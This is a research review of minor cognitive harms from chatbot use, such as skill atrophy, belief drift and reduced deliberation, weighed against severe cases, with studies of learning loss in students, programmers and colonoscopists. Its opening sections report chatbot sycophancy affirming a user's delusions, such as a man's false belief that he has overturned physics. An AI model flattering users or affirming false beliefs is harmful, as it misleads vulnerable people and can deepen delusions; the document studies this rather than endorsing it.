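# Minor cognitive harms from conversational AI: how to measure them and weigh them against severe cases

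## Background: minor effects, severe cases and the dispute over which matters more

Conversational AI means AI systems that people talk to by text or speech, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Most people call them chatbots. Researchers have linked chatbot use to harms ranging from a slight loss of practice at writing to psychosis and suicide, and they disagree about which deserve the most attention. Two invented users illustrate this range.

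An insurance clerk starts using a chatbot to summarise claims. In the first month she checks every summary against the file and finds a mistake each week. The mistakes become rarer, and by summer she opens the file only when something looks odd. After a year she forwards the summaries unread, and when the system fails one afternoon, she takes twice as long to write one as she used to. Nobody would call her ill, and she may process more claims than before.

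The other user is a 35-year-old man who asks a chatbot about his idea for a new source of energy and is told that it is original. He talks to the chatbot most nights, it answers each of his doubts with more praise, and within weeks he is sure that he has overturned physics. He hardly sleeps, gives up his job to work on the discovery and breaks with his wife, who does not believe in it. His conversations are an example of a delusional spiral, in which a user grows increasingly certain of a false belief that the chatbot affirms. One suspected cause is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or affirm the user whether or not it is warranted.

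Real cases resemble his. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes participants who believed they and a chatbot had discovered fantastical technologies. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 reports collected by a support group, about half of them from relatives, partners or friends. Raters with clinical experience found delusional beliefs in 102 reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had affirmed them. More than half of the 185 reports mentioned isolation, about a sixth mentioned a lost job, and four described a suicide. People sent in these reports because they already believed a chatbot had done harm, so the collection cannot show how common such cases are or whether the chatbot caused them.

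The man is a severe case, meaning a person who suffers grave harm linked to chatbot use, such as delusions, self-harm or death. The clerk suffered at most a minor harm, a loss too small to count as illness or crisis in one person. Such a loss may matter because many people have it or because it builds up.

Three minor effects recur in the research. Skill atrophy is the loss of an ability through lack of practice. It does not include failing to learn the ability in the first place, as when a student never learns to write an essay. Belief drift is a gradual change in a person's beliefs or confidence over repeated conversations, often unnoticed. Reduced deliberation means that a person does less of their own checking and reasoning before accepting an answer or making a decision. All three can follow from cognitive offloading, which is handing a mental task to a tool or another person. Offloading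 is not harmful in itself, and people do it even when they write a shopping list.

### Harm as a distribution

Comparing the clerk with the man requires knowing how many people are like each of them. A harm severity distribution gives the number of people who suffer harm of each severity over a set period. The numbers below are invented and only illustrate the form.

| Severity | Example | Users per 1,000,000 in one year |
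|---|---|---|
| No harm | Uses a chatbot for recipes and letters, with no loss | 800,000 |
| Minor harm | Checks less, and writes a little worse unaided | 190,000 |
| Moderate harm | Loses sleep and friends to months of compulsive use | 9,900 |
| Severe case | Suffers delusions, self-harm or death | 100 |

In this table, minor harms outnumber severe cases by 1,900 to 1. Severe cases do more harm in total only if the average severe case is more than 1,900 times as bad as the average minor harm. Epidemiologists compare illnesses in this way using disability weights, which are numbers from 0 (full health) to 1 (as bad as death) for how much health a person loses during a year with a condition.

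The phrase "long tail" is ambiguous here. Statisticians use "tail" for the thin end of a distribution, which on a graph of harms by severity is where the rare, severe cases lie. In common speech, "the long tail" has come to mean nearly the opposite, the many small items that follow a few big ones. A "long tail of AI harms" could therefore mean a handful of deaths or a hundred million people becoming slightly lazier readers. It is safer to speak of minor harms and severe cases, and to use "tail" only for the severe cases.

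Both minor effects and severe cases could involve many people. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users. The number of distinct people may be lower because the method that the company's researchers described in 2025 counts logins, and browser cookies for visitors who do not log in, so one person can appear several times (Radar Digital, *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*). Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in October 2026, a gain of 350 million in a year (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). The two totals overlap to an unknown degree, and adding them would count many people twice.

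Surveys avoid some of these problems because they also reach people who don't use chatbots. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) cites a nationally representative survey in which 57% of American adults used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. About a fifth of college-educated adults used it daily, compared with 8% of those without a college education. If the figure of 1.2 billion weekly users is roughly right, a harm that affects one in a million of them affects 1,200 people.

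### How researchers detect a small effect

Nobody could tell from the clerk alone whether the chatbot had weakened her skill, because she might have been tired or bored. Researchers therefore look for minor harms in group averages, and their best tool is the randomised trial. They randomly assign people to use a chatbot, a different version of it, or none, then compare the groups. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, ability, mood and everything else, so any difference at the end that is too large to be explained by luck must come from the chatbot.

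This reasoning applies only to factors that were randomly assigned. In a four-week trial of ChatGPT by Fang and colleagues, with nearly 1,000 participants, those who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier. But participants chose how long to talk, so the link may arise because lonely people talk more.

Trials often report their results as an effect size, written d:

d = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation within the groups

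The standard deviation measures how widely people within a group differ. Suppose that people who worked without a chatbot average 100 points on a reasoning test, that chatbot users average 97, and that the standard deviation is 15. Then d is 3 ÷ 15, or 0.2, which psychologists by convention call small. If scores follow a bell curve and each pair consists of a randomly chosen non-user and user, the non-user scores higher in about 56 pairs out of 100, compared with 50 if there were no difference between the groups. The average also doesn't show how the loss is distributed. The difference is 3 points whether every user loses 3 or one in ten loses 30 and the rest lose nothing.

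Trials have other limits. Participants drop out, must use the chatbot on the researchers' schedule, and may behave differently if they know someone is logging their conversations (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026, *Long-term Measurements*). Trials also miss most severe cases. At the invented rate of 100 in a million, a year-long trial with 1,000 chatbot users would have about a 90% chance of including none. We therefore learn about minor effects from averages and about severe cases from individual reports, which is partly why people argue past each other about them.

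### The prevention paradox

The idea that small risks to many people can matter more than large risks to a few comes from preventive medicine. The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose set it out in the 1980s. *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* (Vineis, 2025) restates his point that a large number of people at small risk may produce more cases of disease than a small number at high risk. One of Rose's examples was Down's syndrome. Mothers aged 40 and over ran by far the highest risk, but they had only 1% of all births and 13% of the affected babies. Mothers under 30 ran the lowest risk but had half of the affected babies, because they had 78% of all births.

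As a consequence, a measure that greatly benefits a population may offer little to each person who takes part, which Rose called the "prevention paradox". Many later writers use the name for the underlying observation that many people at low risk can produce more cases than a few at high risk, and that is the sense that matters for chatbots. *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention* gives the example of alcohol, where moderate drinkers account for most of the related disease because there are so many of them. Walsh, Wallace and colleagues, in *How many future dementia cases would be missed*, tested the idea on a British population over 29 years and found that most dementia arose among people whom doctors would have considered at normal risk.

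The pattern does not always hold. *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population*, a study of smoking, notes that concentrating on a high-risk group can be more efficient when many of the cases come from that group.

Applying the paradox to chatbots requires a further argument, because Rose was counting cases of one disease, and a heart attack is as bad for a low-risk patient as for a high-risk one. The clerk, however, does not have a mild case of what the man has. Rose's reasoning could still apply in two ways. Small changes in many users might produce some of the severe cases, which depends on whether the two share a cause and on how much a slight shift across a whole population affects the number of people at its extremes. Or the minor losses might count as harm in their own right, in which case someone has to weigh them and add them up, as researchers have done for gambling.

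### Three views of what matters most

People who write about these harms take three broad positions. These partly answer different questions, so one person can hold more than one. For instance, someone might think that minor harms are larger in total and still want regulators to deal with severe cases first.

**Common small effects may be most of the harm, but AI researchers rarely study them.** *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers from the leading AI conferences. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, 10 dealt with threats to users' cognitive and mental health, and none dealt with deskilling, the gradual loss of skills through reliance on AI. The paper's explanation is partly that a violent or hateful answer is easy to see, while the loss of a skill shows only across many conversations. The count covers technical conferences, and psychologists publish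 elsewhere, so it is better evidence of neglect by the people who build these systems than by science as a whole.

Mitchell and colleagues similarly criticize safety testing for mostly examining single conversations, which misses persuasion that happens in small amounts across many. Parikh and colleagues compare short experiments on AI use to studying diet by measuring one meal in a laboratory. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) adds that the effects of repeated reliance can accumulate and are hard to reverse, and that workers cannot always opt out because employers increasingly expect them to use chatbots. The blog essay *On 'AI psychosis'* goes furthest, suggesting that a milder unhealthy relationship with AI, marked by weaker analytical skills, may be "more sinister" than the acute cases.

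None of these works totals the harm from minor effects and from severe cases. Chalkidis and Søgaard claim only that deskilling is overlooked, not that it is the larger problem, and the harms they call neglected also include addiction and mental health. Combining their complaint with Rose's arithmetic produces the stronger claim, along with the criticism that current policy misdirects effort by attending to severe cases. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* describes a similar pull in drug prevention, where focusing on high-risk individuals is appealing because they seem most likely to benefit. *On 'AI psychosis'* lists safeguards for chatbots, including filters that detect long circular dialogues, refusal to play along with delusions, and hand-offs to clinicians, none of which would help the clerk.

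**Severe cases deserve priority.** Morrin and colleagues treated their work as urgent because the reports described potentially severe harm and no surveillance data existed. They want researchers to follow users over time and record such harms as they occur, but they do not rank severe harms above minor ones. The argument for that ranking is mostly moral. Death is irreversible, and many people would refuse to trade one death against any number of minor harms, such as slightly worse letters. There is also a practical argument, which Rose granted despite his interest in whole populations. Protecting people at high risk puts limited resources where each person gains most, and any side effects then fall on those with the most to gain.

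It helps to be able to identify these people beforehand. About a third of the reports Morrin and colleagues studied mentioned an earlier mental illness. In 45%, the raters suspected the onset of a new one, though they agreed only modestly on this.

**The small effects may be unproven, temporary or outweighed by benefits.** Parikh and colleagues list the effect of chronic AI use on cognition among unanswered research questions, and note that the most rigorous studies tested models that newer ones have since surpassed. The effects may also be temporary, since a clerk who has stopped checking can start again and a rusty skill may come back with practice. A study that ends with the last chatbot session cannot show whether a loss lasts.

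The doubt about benefits is more fundamental, because it concerns what counts as a loss. Chalkidis and Søgaard themselves cite the calculator, which makes adults who already know arithmetic more productive with little or no loss of ability. They also describe the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers's "extended mind" theory, which holds that a reliable tool becomes part of its user's thinking. On that theory, the clerk and her chatbot together may be better at claims than she ever was alone, and we learn little about her from the afternoon when the system failed. Parikh and colleagues allow that AI use may help, harm or do both, perhaps with benefits at moderate levels and harms at the extremes. They mention patients who use it to understand medical terms and prepare questions for their doctors.

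Sceptics can demand proof that chatbots were the cause in severe cases as well, because among a billion users, many would develop psychosis in any given year even if they had never talked to a chatbot.

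## Deciding which changes count as harm

The insurance clerk takes twice as long to write a summary as she used to, but she may get through more claims than before. Under a workable definition, she belongs in the row for minor harm only if three conditions are met: her chatbot use caused the change, the change leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been, and the loss matters to her or to someone else.

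It is easy to confuse what would otherwise have happened with what happened before. Suppose the clerk once wrote a summary in 20 minutes and now needs 40, while similar colleagues who never used a chatbot have slowed to 25 because claim files have grown longer. The chatbot has then added 15 minutes per summary, not 20.

Skills also fade whenever people stop using them. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 53 studies in which the loss grew to about 1.4 standard deviations after a year without use. It fits a curve to those results, in which half of the eventual loss occurs within about 48 days for cognitive skills and about 106 days for physical skills. If the clerk had moved to a job with no summaries to write, she might have lost just as much, so her loss can be attributed to the chatbot only if it is the reason she stopped writing them.

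AI use also has to be compared with what the person would realistically have done without it. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people learned about a topic through either an AI system or Google search, then gave a friend advice without any technology. Those who had used AI gave shorter and less helpful advice. That is a loss compared with searching the web, but someone who would never have looked the topic up might have gained from using AI.

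### Four hard cases

The loss of a skill can be trivial in one person and serious across a group. After twenty years of satellite navigation, a ship's navigator may no longer be able to find her position by the stars. This makes no difference unless the signal fails, and even then the loss is almost harmless if a second officer can use a sextant. But if navigators across the whole fleet have lost the skill, a signal failure could leave ships with no one on board who has it. An estimate that adds up people one at a time would miss this.

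Failing to learn a skill can be a harm, just as losing one can. Suppose a schoolboy has a chatbot do his fractions homework, and his test score rises from 30 out of 100 in September to 50 in June. If he would have reached 70 by doing the work himself, the chatbot has left him 20 points worse off, even though a before-and-after comparison shows a gain of 20.

The purpose of a task helps to distinguish the schoolboy's case from the clerk's. An insurer needs the clerk's summary, but the schoolboy's answer to a fractions problem matters only as evidence that he can find it. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) distinguishes handing over a task from handing over the practice that builds a skill, and *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) draws a similar line for learners. Even in schools, though, a claim that students have lost a skill needs evidence. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai,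 Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills.

The third case is a man who believes that crime in his city is rising. Over several weeks of talking with a chatbot, he comes to believe, correctly, that it is falling. This drift in his beliefs has left him better informed. But if he has also stopped checking what the chatbot tells him, he was partly lucky that it was right, and he could be misled next time. An estimate should record his belief and his checking separately, because his belief can become more accurate even as he checks less.

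A manager who dislikes writing reports might give them all to a chatbot and spend the time with clients. If she knows that her writing will suffer and would make the same choice again, it is hard to call the result a harm to her. Critics of gambling research similarly say that small losses may be the price of a pleasure. Her choice is a weaker reason to rule out harm if her employer expects her to use the chatbot, or if colleagues have to correct the reports. She may also never have chosen the combined effect of delegating so many reports. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which concerns medical training, points out that each act of delegation can be reasonable even though together they erode the skill.

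### Losing a skill and losing one's judgement

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the navigator's case and uses it to distinguish deskilling from what it calls situational disempowerment. A person is disempowered in this sense to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements do not reflect their own values, or their actions do not fit those values. "Values" here means deep guiding principles, not passing preferences.

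One of its examples is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince them that the forest is degraded scrubland, which would distort their beliefs. It might pressure them into ranking economic needs above the forest when that is not their own view. Or they might value the forest but, short of time, ask the chatbot to draft a public comment, and the draft might misstate their position. They could still have written the comment themselves, so they are disempowered without having lost any skill. The navigator has lost a skill without being disempowered, because she still knows where she is and goes where she intends.

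Sharma and colleagues therefore judge outcomes rather than capacities. A doctor has great power to mislead a patient, but most patients are not worse off for it. Similarly, a conversation that could distort someone's beliefs does not count as harm for that reason alone. The paper also separates potential from actual disempowerment because the chat logs it studied seldom reveal a user's values.

Others hold that losing a skill can be a harm even while everything goes well, partly because the skill protects against failures. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need solid knowledge of a field to notice an automated system's mistakes and to take over when it fails. A worker who can no longer do the job unaided has lost that protection, much as someone whose house insurance lapses has lost something even if there is never a fire. The value of the protection depends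 on how often the system fails and how bad the failure would be.

The other reason is moral. In *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, Ferdman (2025) accepts that losing a skill such as coding or basket-weaving may be harmless. But Ferdman argues that the capacities to think, create, form relationships and exert one's will are part of what makes a human life go well, so their decline is always a cause for worry. On this account, much of the value of standing on top of Mount Everest comes from having climbed it, so someone who arrives by helicopter misses that value. The argument depends on a contested theory of the good life. Someone who thinks people are harmed only when their lives feel worse, or when they get less of what they want, can reject it.

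Sharma and colleagues accept that deskilling disempowers people when the lost skill is integral to seeing the world accurately, so the practical disagreement with them is narrower than it looks. Checking a chatbot's answers is often such a skill. If the clerk can no longer tell a wrong summary from a right one, she has lost a skill and will also hold false beliefs about claims. If she still can but doesn't check, her problem is reduced deliberation.

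### Whether the tool is part of the mind

The extended-mind theory leads to a more radical objection, that the clerk has lost nothing. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to remember. He and Inga both want to visit a museum on 53rd Street. Inga remembers the address, and Otto finds it in his notebook. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so they conclude that he believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. More generally, they argue that a process that would count as thinking inside the head also counts as thinking outside it. On this view, removing the outside part lowers a person's competence just as removing part of the brain would. Testing the clerk without her chatbot would then be like testing Otto without his notebook.

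Chatbots have outages, while brains go everywhere with their owners. But Clark and Chalmers point out that brains also temporarily lose capacities, during sleep or intoxication, and argue that a resource need only be generally available when the person needs it. The philosopher Brie Gertler agrees that Otto's notebook is as much a part of his mind as his stored beliefs are, but concludes that stored beliefs matter less to the mind than philosophers assume.

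The more serious difficulty for chatbots is trust. Clowes, Smart and Heersmink explain in *The Ethics of the Extended Mind* that Otto's notebook counts as part of his mind because it is readily accessible, he relies on it, and he automatically accepts what it contains. Margondai and colleagues point out that users should not automatically accept a chatbot's output, since chatbots can be confidently wrong. A sensible user's chatbot is therefore "consulted, not extended". The chatbot was not part of the clerk's mind while she checked every summary, and it could become part of it only once she stopped the checks that protected her customers.

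Even if the theory is right, it does not remove the harm. Clark and Chalmers note that interfering with someone's surroundings can matter morally as much as interfering with the person. If the chatbot is part of the clerk's mind, then a company that withdraws it, or changes it without telling her, interferes with her mind. The theory is a good reason to test people with their usual tools as well as without them. It also makes dependence on the supplier more serious.

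### Gross harm and net harm

Gross harm is the total of people's losses, and net harm is that total minus their gains. Suppose the chatbot saves the clerk 24 minutes on each of 1,000 summaries a year, or 400 hours. It fails on three afternoons, and each time she has to write four summaries, taking 15 minutes longer over each than she would have without a year of chatbot use. She loses 3 hours in total. Because she no longer checks, 12 more customers a year also receive a wrong payment than if she had done the work herself.

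The clerk's gross loss is 3 hours and her net gain is 397. Reporting only the loss would make a very useful tool look like a nuisance, while reporting only the net gain would leave out the 12 customers, who did not share in the time saved. A net figure can also hide avoidable harm. If a brief check of each summary would catch most of the mistakes, the clerk could keep most of her 400 hours without passing those mistakes on.

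The timing of a measurement can also hide harm. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) warns that AI systems optimised for immediate helpfulness may undermine people's long-term capabilities. If so, a net figure for the first month will be too favourable, because the gains come at once and the losses come later. Chalkidis and Søgaard make a related complaint about a report on ChatGPT use that OpenAI helped to write. The report is positive about the welfare gains when people cheaply replace human services and interactions with AI, but does not consider whether the replacement might harm them.

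It is better to subtract gains from losses only when both affect the same ability in the same person. If a student learns less about fractions from one exercise and more from another, the two effects combine into a single change in how well he knows fractions. Time saved, enjoyment and benefits to other people belong in a separate column beside the harms, so that readers can see who gained and who lost and do any further subtraction themselves.

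### Treating ordinary change as illness

Counting minor harms may lead researchers to treat ordinary life as a medical problem. In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam coined the term "concept creep" for the spread of psychologists' ideas of harm, such as trauma, bullying and addiction, to new kinds of events and to milder ones. Counting minor harms risks the second kind of spread. Chalkidis and Søgaard describe a proposal to recognise a "Generative AI Addiction Syndrome" as a clinical condition, though it is not a formal diagnosis. They also use "brainrot" as a name for cognitive decline.

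Such language goes beyond the evidence. Cash and colleagues expect people who hand a skill over entirely to lose it or fail to learn it, but think that basic abilities such as working memory and attention may be more resilient. People have worried about new tools before. Plato's Socrates warned that writing would weaken memory, and Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, note that earlier aids often led people to reorganise their thinking rather than think worse. They add that generative AI may differ because it produces explanations and weighs alternatives, work that earlier tools left to their users. Rao, in *‘Deskilling’*, quotes advice in The Atlantic to resist "the tug of sentimentality" when hard-won abilities become obsolete.

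The usual reply is that researchers can measure a loss without diagnosing an illness. A transport department can count the minutes that drivers lose in traffic without calling them ill, and those minutes may justify a new bridge. Sharma and colleagues likewise say that they do not aim to pathologise people who defer to others. This answers the objection only if researchers report the loss in its own units. For example, they could report that users took 15 minutes longer without the chatbot. If they instead report "190,000 people harmed by AI", readers may imagine 190,000 patients. Researchers also need to set a minimum size for a harm in advance, or any measurable difference will count as one once the sample is large enough.

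### A checklist, applied to one study

Cash and colleagues describe a study in which high-school students learned a new mathematical concept. One group had an AI tool that would solve the practice problems for them, another had an AI tutor that probed their knowledge without giving them the answers, and a third had no AI. The table applies the criteria to the first group.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
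| Did AI use cause the change? | Probably, since students without AI practised the same concept and did better on a later test that nobody could use AI for. |
| Are the students worse off than they would otherwise have been? | Yes, on that test. |
| Does the loss matter to them or to others? | Yes if later lessons build on the concept, but little if a teacher soon covers it again. |
| Did they knowingly accept the loss? | No, because the researchers decided which tool they had. |
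| Which benefits belong beside the loss? | Higher scores on the practice problems, which are worth little if the aim was to learn. |
| Was the loss avoidable? | Apparently, because students with the AI tutor did no worse on the test than those without AI. |

Given these answers, the loss counts as a minor harm, measured in test points. We can't know how long it lasted unless someone tests the students again.

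## Measuring loss of skill and persistence

The school study in that checklist uses the basic design for detecting a loss of skill. Researchers randomly assign people to practise a task with or without AI, then take the AI away and give everyone the same test. Only that test measures their skill, because scores during practice mostly reflect how good the AI is. A student who copies a correct answer gets full marks whether or not she understands it.

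Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, writes this in symbols. A person's unaided ability is K₀ before the study and K₁ after it, so the change is

ΔK = K₁ − K₀

The effect of AI is the average ΔK among people who practised with it, minus the average ΔK among people who practised without it. The quality of the work people produce with AI, Y, is a separate quantity that can rise while ΔK falls. Usage logs from general-purpose chatbots show Y, but not ΔK, for millions of conversations. Most of what we know about skills therefore comes from experiments with about a thousand people or fewer.

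### Atrophy, failure to learn and a brief slump

A low score after people lose access to the AI can mean that they lost a skill, never learned it, or need a short time to adjust to working without help. The hypothetical averages below show what each case would look like.

| What happened to the AI group | Before | AI just removed | One month later | Group without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrophy | 80 | 70 | 70 | 80 each time |
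| Failure to learn | 30 | 50 | 50 | 30, then 70, then 70 |
| Brief slump | 80 | 70 | 80 | 80 each time |

A study needs a test before people use the AI to distinguish atrophy from failure to learn, because the AI group ends up behind in either case. It also needs a later test to distinguish atrophy from a temporary slump, because either can lower scores from 80 to 70. Few studies include both of these tests and one right after the AI is removed, and most end at that point.

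The length of a study can also help rule out atrophy. According to the curve in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, cognitive skills take weeks to fade, so a drop in performance after 15 minutes with a chatbot must have another cause.

### Fractions and reading

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* describes three experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. About half had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given the model each problem and its solution, so a user could get the right answer by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

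The other two experiments followed the same plan. One used fractions again, and the other used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance test. The table gives results for the final three problems. A negative d means the AI group scored lower.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group / no AI | d | Skipped: AI group / no AI | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
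| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | −0.45 | 20% / 11% | 0.27 |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% / 77% | −0.20 | 10% / 7% | 0.10 |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | −0.42 | 8% / 1% | 0.42 |

The first result is probably too large. To exclude people who could not do fractions, the researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems. But people with GPT-5 could pass by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone and only 6 of the 191 who had AI. The AI group therefore kept weak solvers like those removed from the other group.

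In the repeat experiment, the researchers tested everyone on three easy fraction problems before the AI appeared and used that score to decide whom to exclude. They also gave the comparison group a sidebar with worked examples and removed it when the other group lost the AI, in case losing a familiar panel was distracting. The two groups now lost similar shares of people, about 12% and 13%, and the effect size (d) shrank by more than half, to −0.20. With three problems each, that is one fewer correct answer for every five or six people.

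The evidence that people give up sooner is weaker. In the repeat experiment, the gap in skipping was not statistically significant (p = 0.24, so a gap at least this large would appear about one time in four if AI made no difference). The reading experiment found a clear gap, but it was the smallest of the three experiments and had only one easy question beforehand to check that the groups were alike.

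Skipped problems also counted as wrong, so the solve rate reflects both ability and effort. Of the problems attempted in the repeat, the AI group solved about 79% and the other group about 83%.

Part of the loss is probably a failure to learn, because people without AI had to solve 11 fraction problems themselves before the test. Part may be a temporary slump after losing the AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* suggests that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels harder than before. The experiments cannot separate these two causes because the test came immediately after the AI was removed.

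### Asking for answers or for hints

In the repeated experiment, the researchers asked people in the AI group how they had used it. Those who mainly wanted answers, 61% of the group, solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the 77% in the comparison group. Because people chose how to use the AI, these results don't establish that asking for answers caused the lower score or that hints are harmless.

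But people chose how to use the AI, so the differences in their scores may not be due to how they used it. The 37 people who said they had ignored it solved 89%. Ignoring it would not have improved their skill with fractions, since their experience was practically the same as the comparison group's. They were probably more able or more determined from the start, although the three easy problems beforehand had not shown it. Similarly, the people who asked for answers may have included more who found fractions hard or dull.

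A trial in real lessons gives better evidence on this point because the researchers decided which kind of help each student received. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in mathematics lessons at a large high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial covered nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms, with four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. It compared the same three kinds of group as the checklist: students with ordinary GPT-4, students with GPT-4 instructed to give hints instead of solutions, and students with no AI.

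Fan reports that students with ordinary GPT-4 did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on an exam taken without AI. These are relative figures, so if students without AI averaged 60 marks on the exam, the GPT-4 group averaged about 50. Students with the version that gave hints did 127% better in practice and about as well as students without AI on the exam. The hints seem to have prevented the harm, but the much higher practice scores did not reflect extra learning.

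The students who had AI also overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where Hamsa Bastani works.

### Programmers learning a new tool

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether working adults show the same loss. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had 35 minutes for two tasks, and half had a chatbot that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

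The chatbot group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 than the group without it (Cohen's d = 0.74) and was not significantly faster. Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the work, gives the averages as 50% and 67%, a gap of 17 percentage points, but 4.15 points out of 27 is about 15. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. People without the chatbot had run into more errors and had to fix them, which probably taught them how to find errors.

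None of the participants knew Trio beforehand, so the chatbot group failed to learn a skill rather than losing one they already had. More than half of the participants had programmed for at least seven years, but the chatbot group scored lower on average at every level of experience.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and grouped the chatbot users by six patterns of use. The seven people who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65% on the quiz, about the same as the group without AI. The four who had the chatbot write everything averaged 39%, and the four who repeatedly had it find and fix their mistakes averaged 24%. Two people who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86%. Because the researchers formed these tiny groups after the fact and people chose their own approach, the results can help researchers decide what to test next but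 can't establish which approaches work.

Shen and Tamkin told participants to finish as fast as they could, which encourages copying and so affects the size of the result. The experiment used a conversational assistant, and Shen and Tamkin expect larger losses from tools that write code without a conversation, because people often think about the problem while composing a question.

In an early pilot of the trial, 35% of the people in the group without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after a stricter warning. This makes the two groups more alike and hides part of any loss. Shen and Tamkin moved to another recruitment platform and used the recordings to check for AI use.

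### A sign of the same loss outside experiments

The school trial lasted four sessions. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar effect in ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require moving points on a screen. Anything that affects both kinds equally, such as a weaker group of students, does not change the difference between them.

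In the almost three years after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31% for high-school students and 9% for middle-school students, with no detectable change for fifth-graders. Response times on college placement tests showed a similar but smaller shift when the tests were unsupervised, and no shift when they were supervised.

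The researchers measured learning with questions that the platform had assigned at random in supervised placement tests. The odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If 70% of students had answered correctly before, a fall of that size would leave about 64%. On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%. A change in the curriculum would be unlikely to cause both the fall on supervised tests and the rise on unsupervised ones.

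The study has 3.2 million records of study time, but its estimate is imprecise because the supervised comparison rests on only 6,698 answers. The data are consistent with a fall in the odds of between 2% and 44%. The study also has no record of which students used AI. Because it compares successive groups of students, it suggests that people learned less, not that anyone lost what they knew.

### Doctors who already had the skill

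Atrophy is harder to study because researchers need people who were already good at something and who have used AI for long enough. The best-known attempt concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The AI marks suspicious spots on the video. It is not a chatbot, so the results apply to chatbots only by analogy.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish clinics introduced AI assistance. The 19 doctors, who averaged 28 years of experience, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The drop remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

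No group of doctors went without AI throughout, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the result. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Doctors may have hurried, but the study has no data on how long they spent looking. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), a critique by a Stanford gastroenterologist, warns that the missing data could matter a great deal and that the two sets of patients probably still differed in ways the adjustment missed.

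The study's figures add two reasons for doubt. Detection fell most at the two clinics where it had been highest, as often happens after an unusually good spell. When doctors used the AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still fewer than before the clinics introduced it. Either their skill had fallen so far that the AI made up only part of the loss, or the patients and the workload had changed.

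*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before they had the AI and in 27.2% after they stopped using it. Less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% of patients before, 39.5% with the AI and 36.3% after. Once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors' rate after the AI was no real improvement on their rate before it.

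Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped and may have regained any skill they had lost. However, the Norwegian trial could have missed a modest loss, because its results for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection held steady after doctors began using AI, though improvement for other reasons over those years could have hidden a loss. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study.

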